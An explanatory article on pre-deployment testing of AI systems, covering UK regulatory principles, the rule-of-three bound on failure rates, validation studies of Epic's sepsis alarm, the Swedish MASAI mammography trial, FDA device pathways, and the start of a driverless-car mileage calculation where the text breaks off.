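# Testing and proving AI systems before deployment, and the quality of their training data

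## What it means to test and prove an AI system

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before deployment means gathering evidence that it does what its maker claims and that its failures will be rare or mild enough to accept. With ordinary software, a tester can read the rules that a programmer wrote. Most modern AI systems instead learn their behaviour from examples, a process called machine learning, and nobody can check the result line by line. A tester therefore has to study both how the system behaves and the examples it learned from, because a system that learns from faulty examples reproduces the faults.

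In July 2022, Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Command Paper 728), which proposed six principles for the country's existing regulators to apply. Under the second principle, a system's "functioning, resilience and security" should be "tested and proven", and the data used for its training and deployment should be "relevant, high quality, representative and contextualised". Context and proportionality limit both demands. Ministers justified both demands on the commercial ground that AI research and sales depend on public confidence.

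Suppose a supermarket chain wants to install checkout scales that recognise loose fruit and vegetables by camera and charge the right price.

Functioning means that the scale does this in normal use. The policy paper calls for systems that reliably do what they "intend and claim to do". The claim matters because a tester needs something specific to check. "Smart checkout" is too vague, but a tester can check whether a scale correctly names the 120 products in the chain's range.

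Resilience concerns conditions the maker did not plan for, such as a wet plastic bag, a failing lamp, or a fruit the shop has never sold before. A resilient scale still gets the answer right or fails safely, for instance by showing the shopper a menu. Security concerns people who want the scale to go wrong, such as a shopper who tapes a picture of an onion to an avocado. It differs from resilience in practice because dishonest shoppers look for the scale's weak spots and tell their friends about them.

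Testing a system is also different from proving that it works. A supermarket chain that has weighed ten thousand apples has tested its scale, but whether it has proven that the scale works depends on which apples it used and how many mistakes it can tolerate. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for testers in British government departments, makes a similar distinction: testing generates evidence about the whole system, evaluation interprets how well the model inside it performs, and assurance is the confidence that the two together justify. The distinction between system and model matters because a model could name every vegetable correctly while the till charged last week's prices.

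### The data behind the scale

The chain starts by collecting, say, 50,000 photographs of produce, each labelled with the correct name. Most of these become training data, the examples from which the model learns. Its developers will probably build several versions and compare them on photographs they held back, called validation data. A large gap between a model's accuracy on the training data and on the validation data is a warning sign. In one of Boban's illustrations, a model is 99% accurate on its training data and 85% accurate on validation data, which suggests that it has memorised its examples and learned less about what they show than it seems.

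Validation scores tend to overstate how well the chosen version performs, though. Among ten versions of roughly equal merit, one will happen to suit that particular batch of photographs, and the developers will pick it. So they need another batch, the test data, which they use only to measure the finished system. If they adjust the model after seeing the test result and run the same test again, the test data have become validation data and the chain needs new test data.

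Deployment data are the photographs that the scale takes once it is in the shops. They come without names, so an error may go unnoticed until a customer complains. They may also differ from everything the developers collected. Suppose the original photographs came from three large, bright stores in summer. By November the chain has switched to paper bags, new varieties of apple have arrived, and scales are going into small shops with old lighting. This change in the data is called distribution shift. The model is the same, but its test score no longer reflects its accuracy at the till. Boban recommends watching for distribution shift by measuring the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data, with an alert when the distance passes a set limit.

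The British principle uses four adjectives to describe suitable data. Data are relevant if they record what the system is supposed to decide. The chain might save money by taking its labels from old till records, but some shoppers used to key in "onions" when they were buying avocados. Those records show what people paid for rather than what they took, so a model trained on them would keep undercharging. Data are high quality if they have few wrong labels, missing entries or blurred pictures, all of which somebody can count.

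Representative data cover the people and conditions the system will encounter, with enough examples of each. Matching the real proportions is not always enough. If one item in a thousand is a quince, a proportional set of 50,000 photographs contains about 50 quinces, which may be too few to learn from and is certainly too few to measure a low error rate. Boban suggests checks such as counting examples from every region of the country or setting a minimum share for each group.

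"Contextualised" is the least clear term, and the principle does not explain it. The most natural reading is that data should come with a record of where, when and why they were collected, so that a buyer can judge whether they suit the place where they will be used. Boban asks for much the same thing, a datasheet listing sources, filtering and known limitations.

The principle also applies these adjectives to deployment data. The maker cannot choose what customers put on the scale, but it can state which uses the system is for and build in checks that reject unreadable photographs before they reach the model.

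### Mathematical proof, trials and argument

The principle does not specify what would count as proof. Engineers use the word for at least three things.

A mathematical proof shows that a system cannot break a stated rule for any input within a stated range. It suits software with a short, written rule. Boban gives the example of a benefit for people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, where a handful of cases, including an income of exactly £20,000, is enough to test the rule. Proof is harder for a scale that recognises fruit. A mathematician might prove that brightening a particular photograph by up to 5% never changes the scale's answer from "pear", but could not prove that "pear" was correct, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pear. The proof also applies only to a mathematical description of the device, which probably omits details such as grease on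 the lens.

Statistical evidence comes from trials. To test a scale that identifies produce, for example, testers weigh many items, count the mistakes, and use the count to infer how often the scale will be wrong about other items. They don't need a formal definition of a pear, only someone who can recognize one. Trials can at most put a limit on how often failures happen, and can never rule them out.

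The remaining kind of proof is a reasoned argument from how the system was built and how people will use it. In safety engineering, this argument usually takes the form of a safety case. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2023 consultation response from a partnership of 43 British engineering bodies, describes safety cases as written demonstrations of the hazards in a specific application, the level of risk each poses, and the measures that reduce it. Such an argument can include facts that a test of the model misses. If the scale shows the product's name and the shopper can correct it, a wrong answer does less harm, and a higher error rate may be tolerable.

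A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards, and its author is often the company that wants to sell the product. Publishing the safety case would let outsiders look for gaps, but the National Engineering Policy Centre expects companies to resist giving much detail, to protect their intellectual property.

In practice engineers combine these methods. The same response cites a guide that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a standards body, is preparing on how to verify autonomous systems. The guide covers mathematical proof, simulation, probabilistic estimates, real-world tests for the riskier scenarios, and monitoring that keeps a running system within predicted limits. A safety case is a natural place to put the results together.

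Some practitioners doubt that the word "proof" applies to AI systems. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue in *AI Assurance* that nobody can verify the correctness of systems built on large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, many of them acceptable, so a tester has no single expected output to compare with. They prefer to call testing the continuous reduction of risk. They are right about correctness, but randomness alone does not rule out statistical proof. Dice are random too, and a few thousand throws will show quite firmly how often a die lands on six. If testers can agree on what counts as a failure, they can likewise establish how often a random system fails, though not that it never fails.

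### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials without any failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible. The usual convention puts the line at a chance of 5%, which gives the equation

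(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides yields n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the usual 5% risk of error. The bound is 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 uses, after 300,000.

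The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 300 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. This matters to a regulator with many applicants, because if twenty companies each submit a system that fails 1% of the time, on average one of those systems will complete its trials without a failure.

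If one trial fails, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n. One failure in 300 trials therefore supports only a failure rate below about 1.6%, and the tester needs about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back under 1%.

These figures give the word "proportionality" a definite meaning, which is matching the amount and strength of evidence to the harm a failure could do and the number of people it could reach. A wrong price for a bag of onions costs pennies, so 300 weighings without an error might be enough, and they take five hours at one a minute. If a failure could kill someone, a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable, and a claim a thousand times stricter needs a thousand times as many trials. Those 300,000 trials would take 5,000 hours at the same pace, or nearly seven months of testing day and night.

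Wider use also increases the amount of testing needed. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times a year if people use it a million times a year. To show by failure-free trials alone that a system will fail less than once, on average, over a given number of uses, the tester needs three times as many trials as there will be uses. This soon becomes impractical for a system that is both dangerous and widely used, so its maker has to rely partly on mathematical proof or a safety case. Boban does not make this calculation but reaches a compatible conclusion that light checks are enough for a tool that corrects typing errors, whereas a system that diagnoses illness needs exhaustive testing, possibly with formal verification (mathematical proof) or an outside audit.

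The rule holds only under conditions that real tests often break.

The trials have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of one apple, taken in the same minute under the same lamp, amount to little more than a single trial.

The trials also have to come from real use, in the proportions expected after deployment. A test in the bright stores gives no bound for the dim ones. The same applies to groups within the test. If 15% of 300 clean trials come from small shops, the bound for small shops rests on 45 trials and is about 6.4%, however low the overall bound is. Trials drawn from ordinary use don't cover attackers, who choose their inputs. A trick that ordinary shoppers would stumble on once in a million weighings works every time for someone who knows it, so security testing needs people who attack the system on purpose.

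Finally, the system has to stay the same. A retrained model is a new system, so strictly speaking its count of clean trials restarts from zero. Badagi and colleagues point out that companies that rent a model from a cloud provider may not know when this happens, because the provider can update it without notice.

"300 trials, no failures" therefore means little by itself. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy AI agents, lists what a requirement for such evidence should specify: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. The method is untried, and the paper illustrates it on a fictional bank. The list is still useful for checking any announcement that a system has passed its tests.

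### What became of the principle

The 2022 wording lasted eight months. In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the White Paper that the earlier document had promised. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) merged the principle with a separate one on safety to form "safety, security and robustness", one of five principles. The new principle was less demanding. It replaced the requirement that systems be "tested and proven" with a statement that regulators' implementation "may require" developers and users to "regularly test or carry out due diligence" on functioning, resilience and security.

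The new principle drops the sentence on data and no longer asks for relevant or representative data. The White Paper mentions training data elsewhere, as a possible source of misinformation from chatbots and of stereotypes from image generators, and its fairness principle notes that data protection law covers personal data used in training. None of these passages sets a general requirement for good data. The one addition to the principle is that systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, which makes sense because distribution shift can make a test score unreliable after deployment.

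Neither version had the force of law. The European Union was meanwhile preparing a statute with duties on data and testing, but British ministers argued that rigid requirements would slow innovation and soon go out of date. In the White Paper, the government expected to later require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that they were applying them well enough without a legal duty. The National Engineering Policy Centre reported one Fellow's view that the duty might make little practical difference, since regulators wanted guidance and would probably follow the principles anyway.

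Boban's 2025 framework is closer to the spirit of the 2022 sentence than the White Paper is. It calls for accurate, complete, representative and lawfully obtained data, and for adequate testing before any system goes live. But it covers only the public sector, and by its own description it is neither a checklist nor a rigid standard. Departments may adapt it as they see fit, and its figures, such as a 90% accuracy target, are illustrative.

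### Who has to choose the number

The rule of three converts a tolerable failure rate into a number of trials, but someone must first choose that rate. The 2022 paper expected regulators to do this by setting "risk-based criteria and thresholds" in their own fields.

There is a good case for this arrangement. The harm from a failure depends on the use, and similar technology has very different uses. The White Paper contrasts a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop with a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and notes that even in critical infrastructure some systems only look for scratches on machinery. A single limit on failure rates for all chatbots, or for all infrastructure systems, would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A medicines regulator already knows what error rates doctors work with. It can also weigh the harm of keeping a useful system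 off the market, which regulators told the government they wanted to count as a risk. Lord Harper, who sat in the government that devised the approach, defended it on similar lines in a House of Lords debate in June 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he wanted existing regulators to adopt the principles and opposed a single AI regulator.

Healthcare shows what a sector can do when it has a regulator with powers and a settled field. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI and promised legislative reform and stronger checks after products reach the market. The law firm explains that a single assessment before sale may give too little assurance, because these products change with updates and perform differently across settings. The policy reflects two requirements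 of the rule of three, that the system stay unchanged and that the trials come from real use.

Outside such fields, nobody has to set a threshold. The 2022 paper that expected thresholds also said its principles would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations", and it encouraged regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. Regulators' powers are also uneven. At the time, the data protection regulator could fine those who broke its law, but the equality regulator could not. Some uses have no regulator to set a threshold. The White Paper acknowledges that legal regulators oversee only six kinds of legal service, so an AI system could draft wills or contracts without their oversight.

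Regulators also lack money and expertise. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, which covers a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Three years earlier, the National Engineering Policy Centre had warned that regulators lacked the understanding and time to keep up. Lord Holmes, who has sponsored an AI bill, concludes in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that a voluntary approach covering only some domains is no longer acceptable and that Parliament should legislate across all of them.

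Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the same position on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. British law applies mostly at the point of use, so responsibility falls more on the organisations that deploy a system than on those that build it. The committee wants a bill that puts heavier obligations on riskier systems, with a single AI regulator to enforce it.

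The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) caution in *AI & Human Rights* that a single body for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge that healthcare or legal services require, and might end up applying the same rules to all of them.

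These positions are closer than they look. The argument from expertise is about who should set the tolerable failure rate, while the objection is that nobody is required to set one. A law could require each regulator to publish a rate for the high-risk systems in its field, along with the evidence it will accept, and leave the choice of figure to the people who know the field. This duty would go further than the "due regard" of 2023, but somebody would still need to oversee the will-writing software.

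At the end of 2026 no such duty was imminent. The Labour government's promised bill was late, and one contributor to the committee's inquiry expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use (UK Parliament, 2025). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling to agree how far rules should go. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister accepted that the country cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess their own products, and stressed the work of the AI Security Institute, the government's own team of more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). The reply to the Joint Committee was due on 14 November. About two weeks later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according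 to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The companies can decline, because they work with the institute voluntarily, as the Joint Committee had noted in September.

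## Medical AI: a sepsis alarm and a breast-screening trial

Hundreds of American hospitals installed an AI alarm for sepsis before independent researchers had published a check of its accuracy. In Sweden, by contrast, researchers compared AI-supported breast screening with ordinary screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, then followed them for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

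### The alarm and its accuracy figures

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. Epic Systems makes patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn clinicians of the condition. The model is a formula that turns items in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

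Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold, so the AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses.

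*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, June 2021) reported the first independent test of the model, at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or people that had no part in building it. The team used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and ignored scores that arrived after a clinician had already acted. The model's AUC was 0.63.

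At the hospital's threshold score of 6, the stays fell into the four groups below. The counts come from the study's published totals, by subtraction where necessary.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags. Here it was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, so the model missed two cases in three. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Here it was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The other 17% were wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate.

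A nurse who has just received an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of alerts that are right. It was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, so it may seem odd that seven alerts in eight were false. The explanation is prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition at all, which was 6.6%. Out of 1,000 stays, about 66 involve sepsis and the model catches 22 of them. The other 934 do not, and 17% of 934 is 159 false alerts. The 22 correct alerts are therefore lost among 181. In general,

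positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If half the patients had sepsis, the same model would be right in 66% of its alerts. At the real prevalence and the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2.3% for half the alerts to be right. Any alarm for an uncommon condition has this problem, and a buyer who sees only sensitivity and specificity can easily overlook it.

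Staff who keep answering false alerts begin to ignore them. The Michigan model raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. The alarm could have made the most difference for these patients.

### Why Epic's numbers were higher

Epic objected that the hospital had not tuned the model properly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company considered the threshold a low one that suited a rapid response team wanting to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ordinary ward staff. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have caught fewer sepsis cases than the 33% the model did catch, and it could not have raised the AUC.

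Most of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills, which different hospitals fill in differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. But under the British principle, the labels were weak on relevance, because an alarm is supposed to find cases that clinicians have not yet noticed.

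The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adult patients, which measured how much the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. When researchers included every prediction from the hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they included only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs in the patients' records that doctors already suspected sepsis.

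So the same model at the same hospital could have an AUC of 0.87 or 0.53, depending on which predictions the testers counted. Only the lower figures are relevant to the model's intended purpose of early warning.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients that associated its system with 4% lower mortality among patients with sepsis. Mortality is a better measure than accuracy. But the study compared patients before and after the hospital switched on the alerts, and a hospital that installs a sepsis alarm is probably also giving sepsis more attention in other ways.

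Results also varied considerably between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published external AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in the hospitals' patients are one reason. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from their other illnesses.

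### The second version

All this concerns the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 the company released a second version, which uses a more flexible type of model and lets each hospital retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

The updated version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with those of the outside researchers. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team counted just the predictions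 made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

False alerts remain the main problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alerts.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the study left out those who developed sepsis within their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm catches about 42% of cases there.

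The alarm was also live during the study, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of how the researchers identified sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running the model for about five and a half months without showing clinicians its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results for 198,494 patient encounters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. At one plausible threshold, the model caught 82% of cases under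 the definition used to train it, and 11% of the flagged encounters were true cases. When the team counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test used when clinicians suspect sepsis, the AUC under that definition dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

Any hospital with a few data analysts could run a silent test like this at low cost before putting the system into use. The test cannot show whether patients would fare better with the alarm on, and none of these validation studies shows that either. That would require comparing patients treated with the system to similar patients treated without it.

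### The Swedish trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over part of this work without missing more cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists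 had instructions to read the image before looking at the marks. Because the trial tested radiologists working with the software, its results do not apply to the software on its own.

After each scan, the computer system that stores the images randomly assigned it to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Because assignment was random and each group had more than 50,000 women, the groups were almost certainly alike in age, health and anything else that affects cancer, including factors nobody recorded. In a before-and-after comparison, the groups may differ in these ways. The women and the staff taking the scans did not know which group a scan was in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

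The software failed to process 342 scans. These went to double reading, a safe fallback, and the researchers still counted the women in the AI group. Excluding them would have limited the evaluation to scans the software could process.

The results below combine figures from Hernström and colleagues with the two-year follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

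| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Women without cancer were recalled about equally often, 772 times in the AI group and 765 in the control group. About 30% of recalls in the AI group were correct, compared with 12% of the sepsis alerts at Michigan, even though fewer than 1% of the women were found to have breast cancer. Recalls were more often correct because screening with AI had a specificity of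 98.5%, compared with 83% for the sepsis alarm, and so produced far fewer false alarms.

### Did the extra cancers matter?

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women who have them removed undergo unnecessary surgery. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. These tend to be aggressive and are the most important cancers to catch through screening.

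The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12% reduction. That describes the count fairly, but the count is weak evidence that AI support caused the reduction. The difference of 11 cancers (82 against 93) is smaller than the ordinary chance variation in such a difference, about 13 either way. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction non-significant but still judges the trial a milestone.

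The trial did establish non-inferiority. Before they saw any results, its designers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and 18% is just inside that limit. The British principle left this kind of threshold to regulators, but here the researchers chose it themselves.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which in the AI group was 338 out of 420. A harmless cancer found at screening therefore raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. These figures suggest that most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. They might have appeared at the next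 screening, later, or never.

The types of the 76 cancers suggest that many were worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and they were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. If AI support mainly brings diagnosis forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screening rounds. Data on deaths would take even longer to collect.

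### What a trial adds to an accuracy test

Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, had earlier tested AI retrospectively. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the old mammograms of 429 women who had later been diagnosed with interval cancer, to see whether it would have spotted the tumours. Such a test is quick, cheaper than a trial, and puts nobody at risk. But every woman in this one had cancer, so it could not measure false alarms, and no radiologist had to decide whether to act on the software's marks.

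Even a retrospective test that includes healthy women cannot always show whether the software raised a false alarm. Suppose it flags a shadow that two radiologists passed over years ago, and no cancer appeared afterwards. This has to be counted as a false alarm, although there may have been a small tumour that nobody looked for. In a trial, doctors recall the woman and find out. A trial also measures how the software affects radiologists' work. A radiologist who sees a low score might look less carefully, and any cancers missed as a result count against the AI group.

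Randomisation also let the researchers check for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the analysis was meant to check that halving the number of readers for most scans had not lowered detection.

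In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, noted that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the results cannot show whether the software works equally well for different groups. The trial compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists, but American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to save.

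The European panel cites two studies from elsewhere that also found more cancers with AI support, 17% and 18% more, although neither was randomised. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. Lång said getting started was rather easy, since in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Given the experience with the sepsis alarm, it would be sensible for each region to check the software on its own machines first.

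### What the American regulator requires

No general rule requires companies to run a trial like MASAI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, which are simple products such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. Makers of class II devices, which carry moderate risk, usually have to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, they can apply through a route called De Novo, in which the FDA sets requirements for the new type of device. Class III covers the riskiest products, such as implanted pacemakers. These need premarket approval, and the evidence usually includes clinical trials.

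Most AI devices on the American market got there through the equivalence route. Because this route compares a device with another product, a maker can often meet the standard with accuracy tests on stored patient data, which have the limitations described above. Transpara has both FDA authorisation and the European CE mark, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but a trial was needed to show that one radiologist with the software could replace two on most mammograms.

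Since 2016, American law has excluded certain programs that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from the device classes, provided that the clinicians can review the basis of the advice themselves. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify for this exclusion. Singh concluded from the Michigan results that clinical software needed more oversight from regulators and more open models that outsiders could test.

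### Are trials too slow for software?

The usual objection to requiring trials is that software changes faster than anyone can test it. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. The trial tested only version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so its results may not hold for later versions.

Congress dealt with part of this problem in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve. It can then release those changes without a new application. A plan for mammography software might permit retraining on images from a new scanner if the new version matches the old one's sensitivity and specificity on mammograms the developers have never seen, a test that could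 take days.

This is a reasonable way to handle small updates to a system that has been through a trial. It is much less convincing for a system that never had one, because the plan then compares each version with a predecessor whose benefit nobody has established. The plan also relies on stored data, so it would miss a change in how radiologists react to the software, for example if a new version marked twice as many spots.

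Monitoring after release can catch some of what the plan misses. A screening programme can track its recall and detection rates monthly, although interval cancers take two years to appear. Sepsis alarms are harder to monitor because the alerts influence the treatment decisions that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe changes in clinicians' behaviour after a model goes live as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

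Tests other than trials can also be slow. The first multicentre external validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model involved no randomisation, yet it appeared more than three years after that version's release. The delay arose because nobody had to do the study before hospitals began using the model.

Randomisation itself need not take long to set up. In MASAI it ran automatically during routine screening, and recruitment took 20 months. A programme that had built automatic randomisation into its computer system could use it again to compare a new version of the AI with the old one. Sepsis alarms can also be tested in randomised studies. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the 2026 validation, published one in 2022 on whether an early warning system gets antibiotics to emergency patients sooner.

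Trial size is the harder constraint. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in an outcome that affects fewer than two in every 1,000. No single region could repeat a trial that large for every update, so regions would have to pool their results or accept a quicker measure, such as the number of cancers found at screening.

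## Driverless cars: showing that rare failures are rare enough

Road deaths are far rarer per mile driven than missed cancers were per woman in the Swedish screening trial. In the mid-2010s, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million miles. A company could therefore drive a hundred test cars for years and learn almost nothing about how often they would kill someone.

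### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much driving a proof would take. Both were researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the rule of three, with miles in place of trials, gives the distance n that the cars must cover without a death:

n ≈ 3 / r = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

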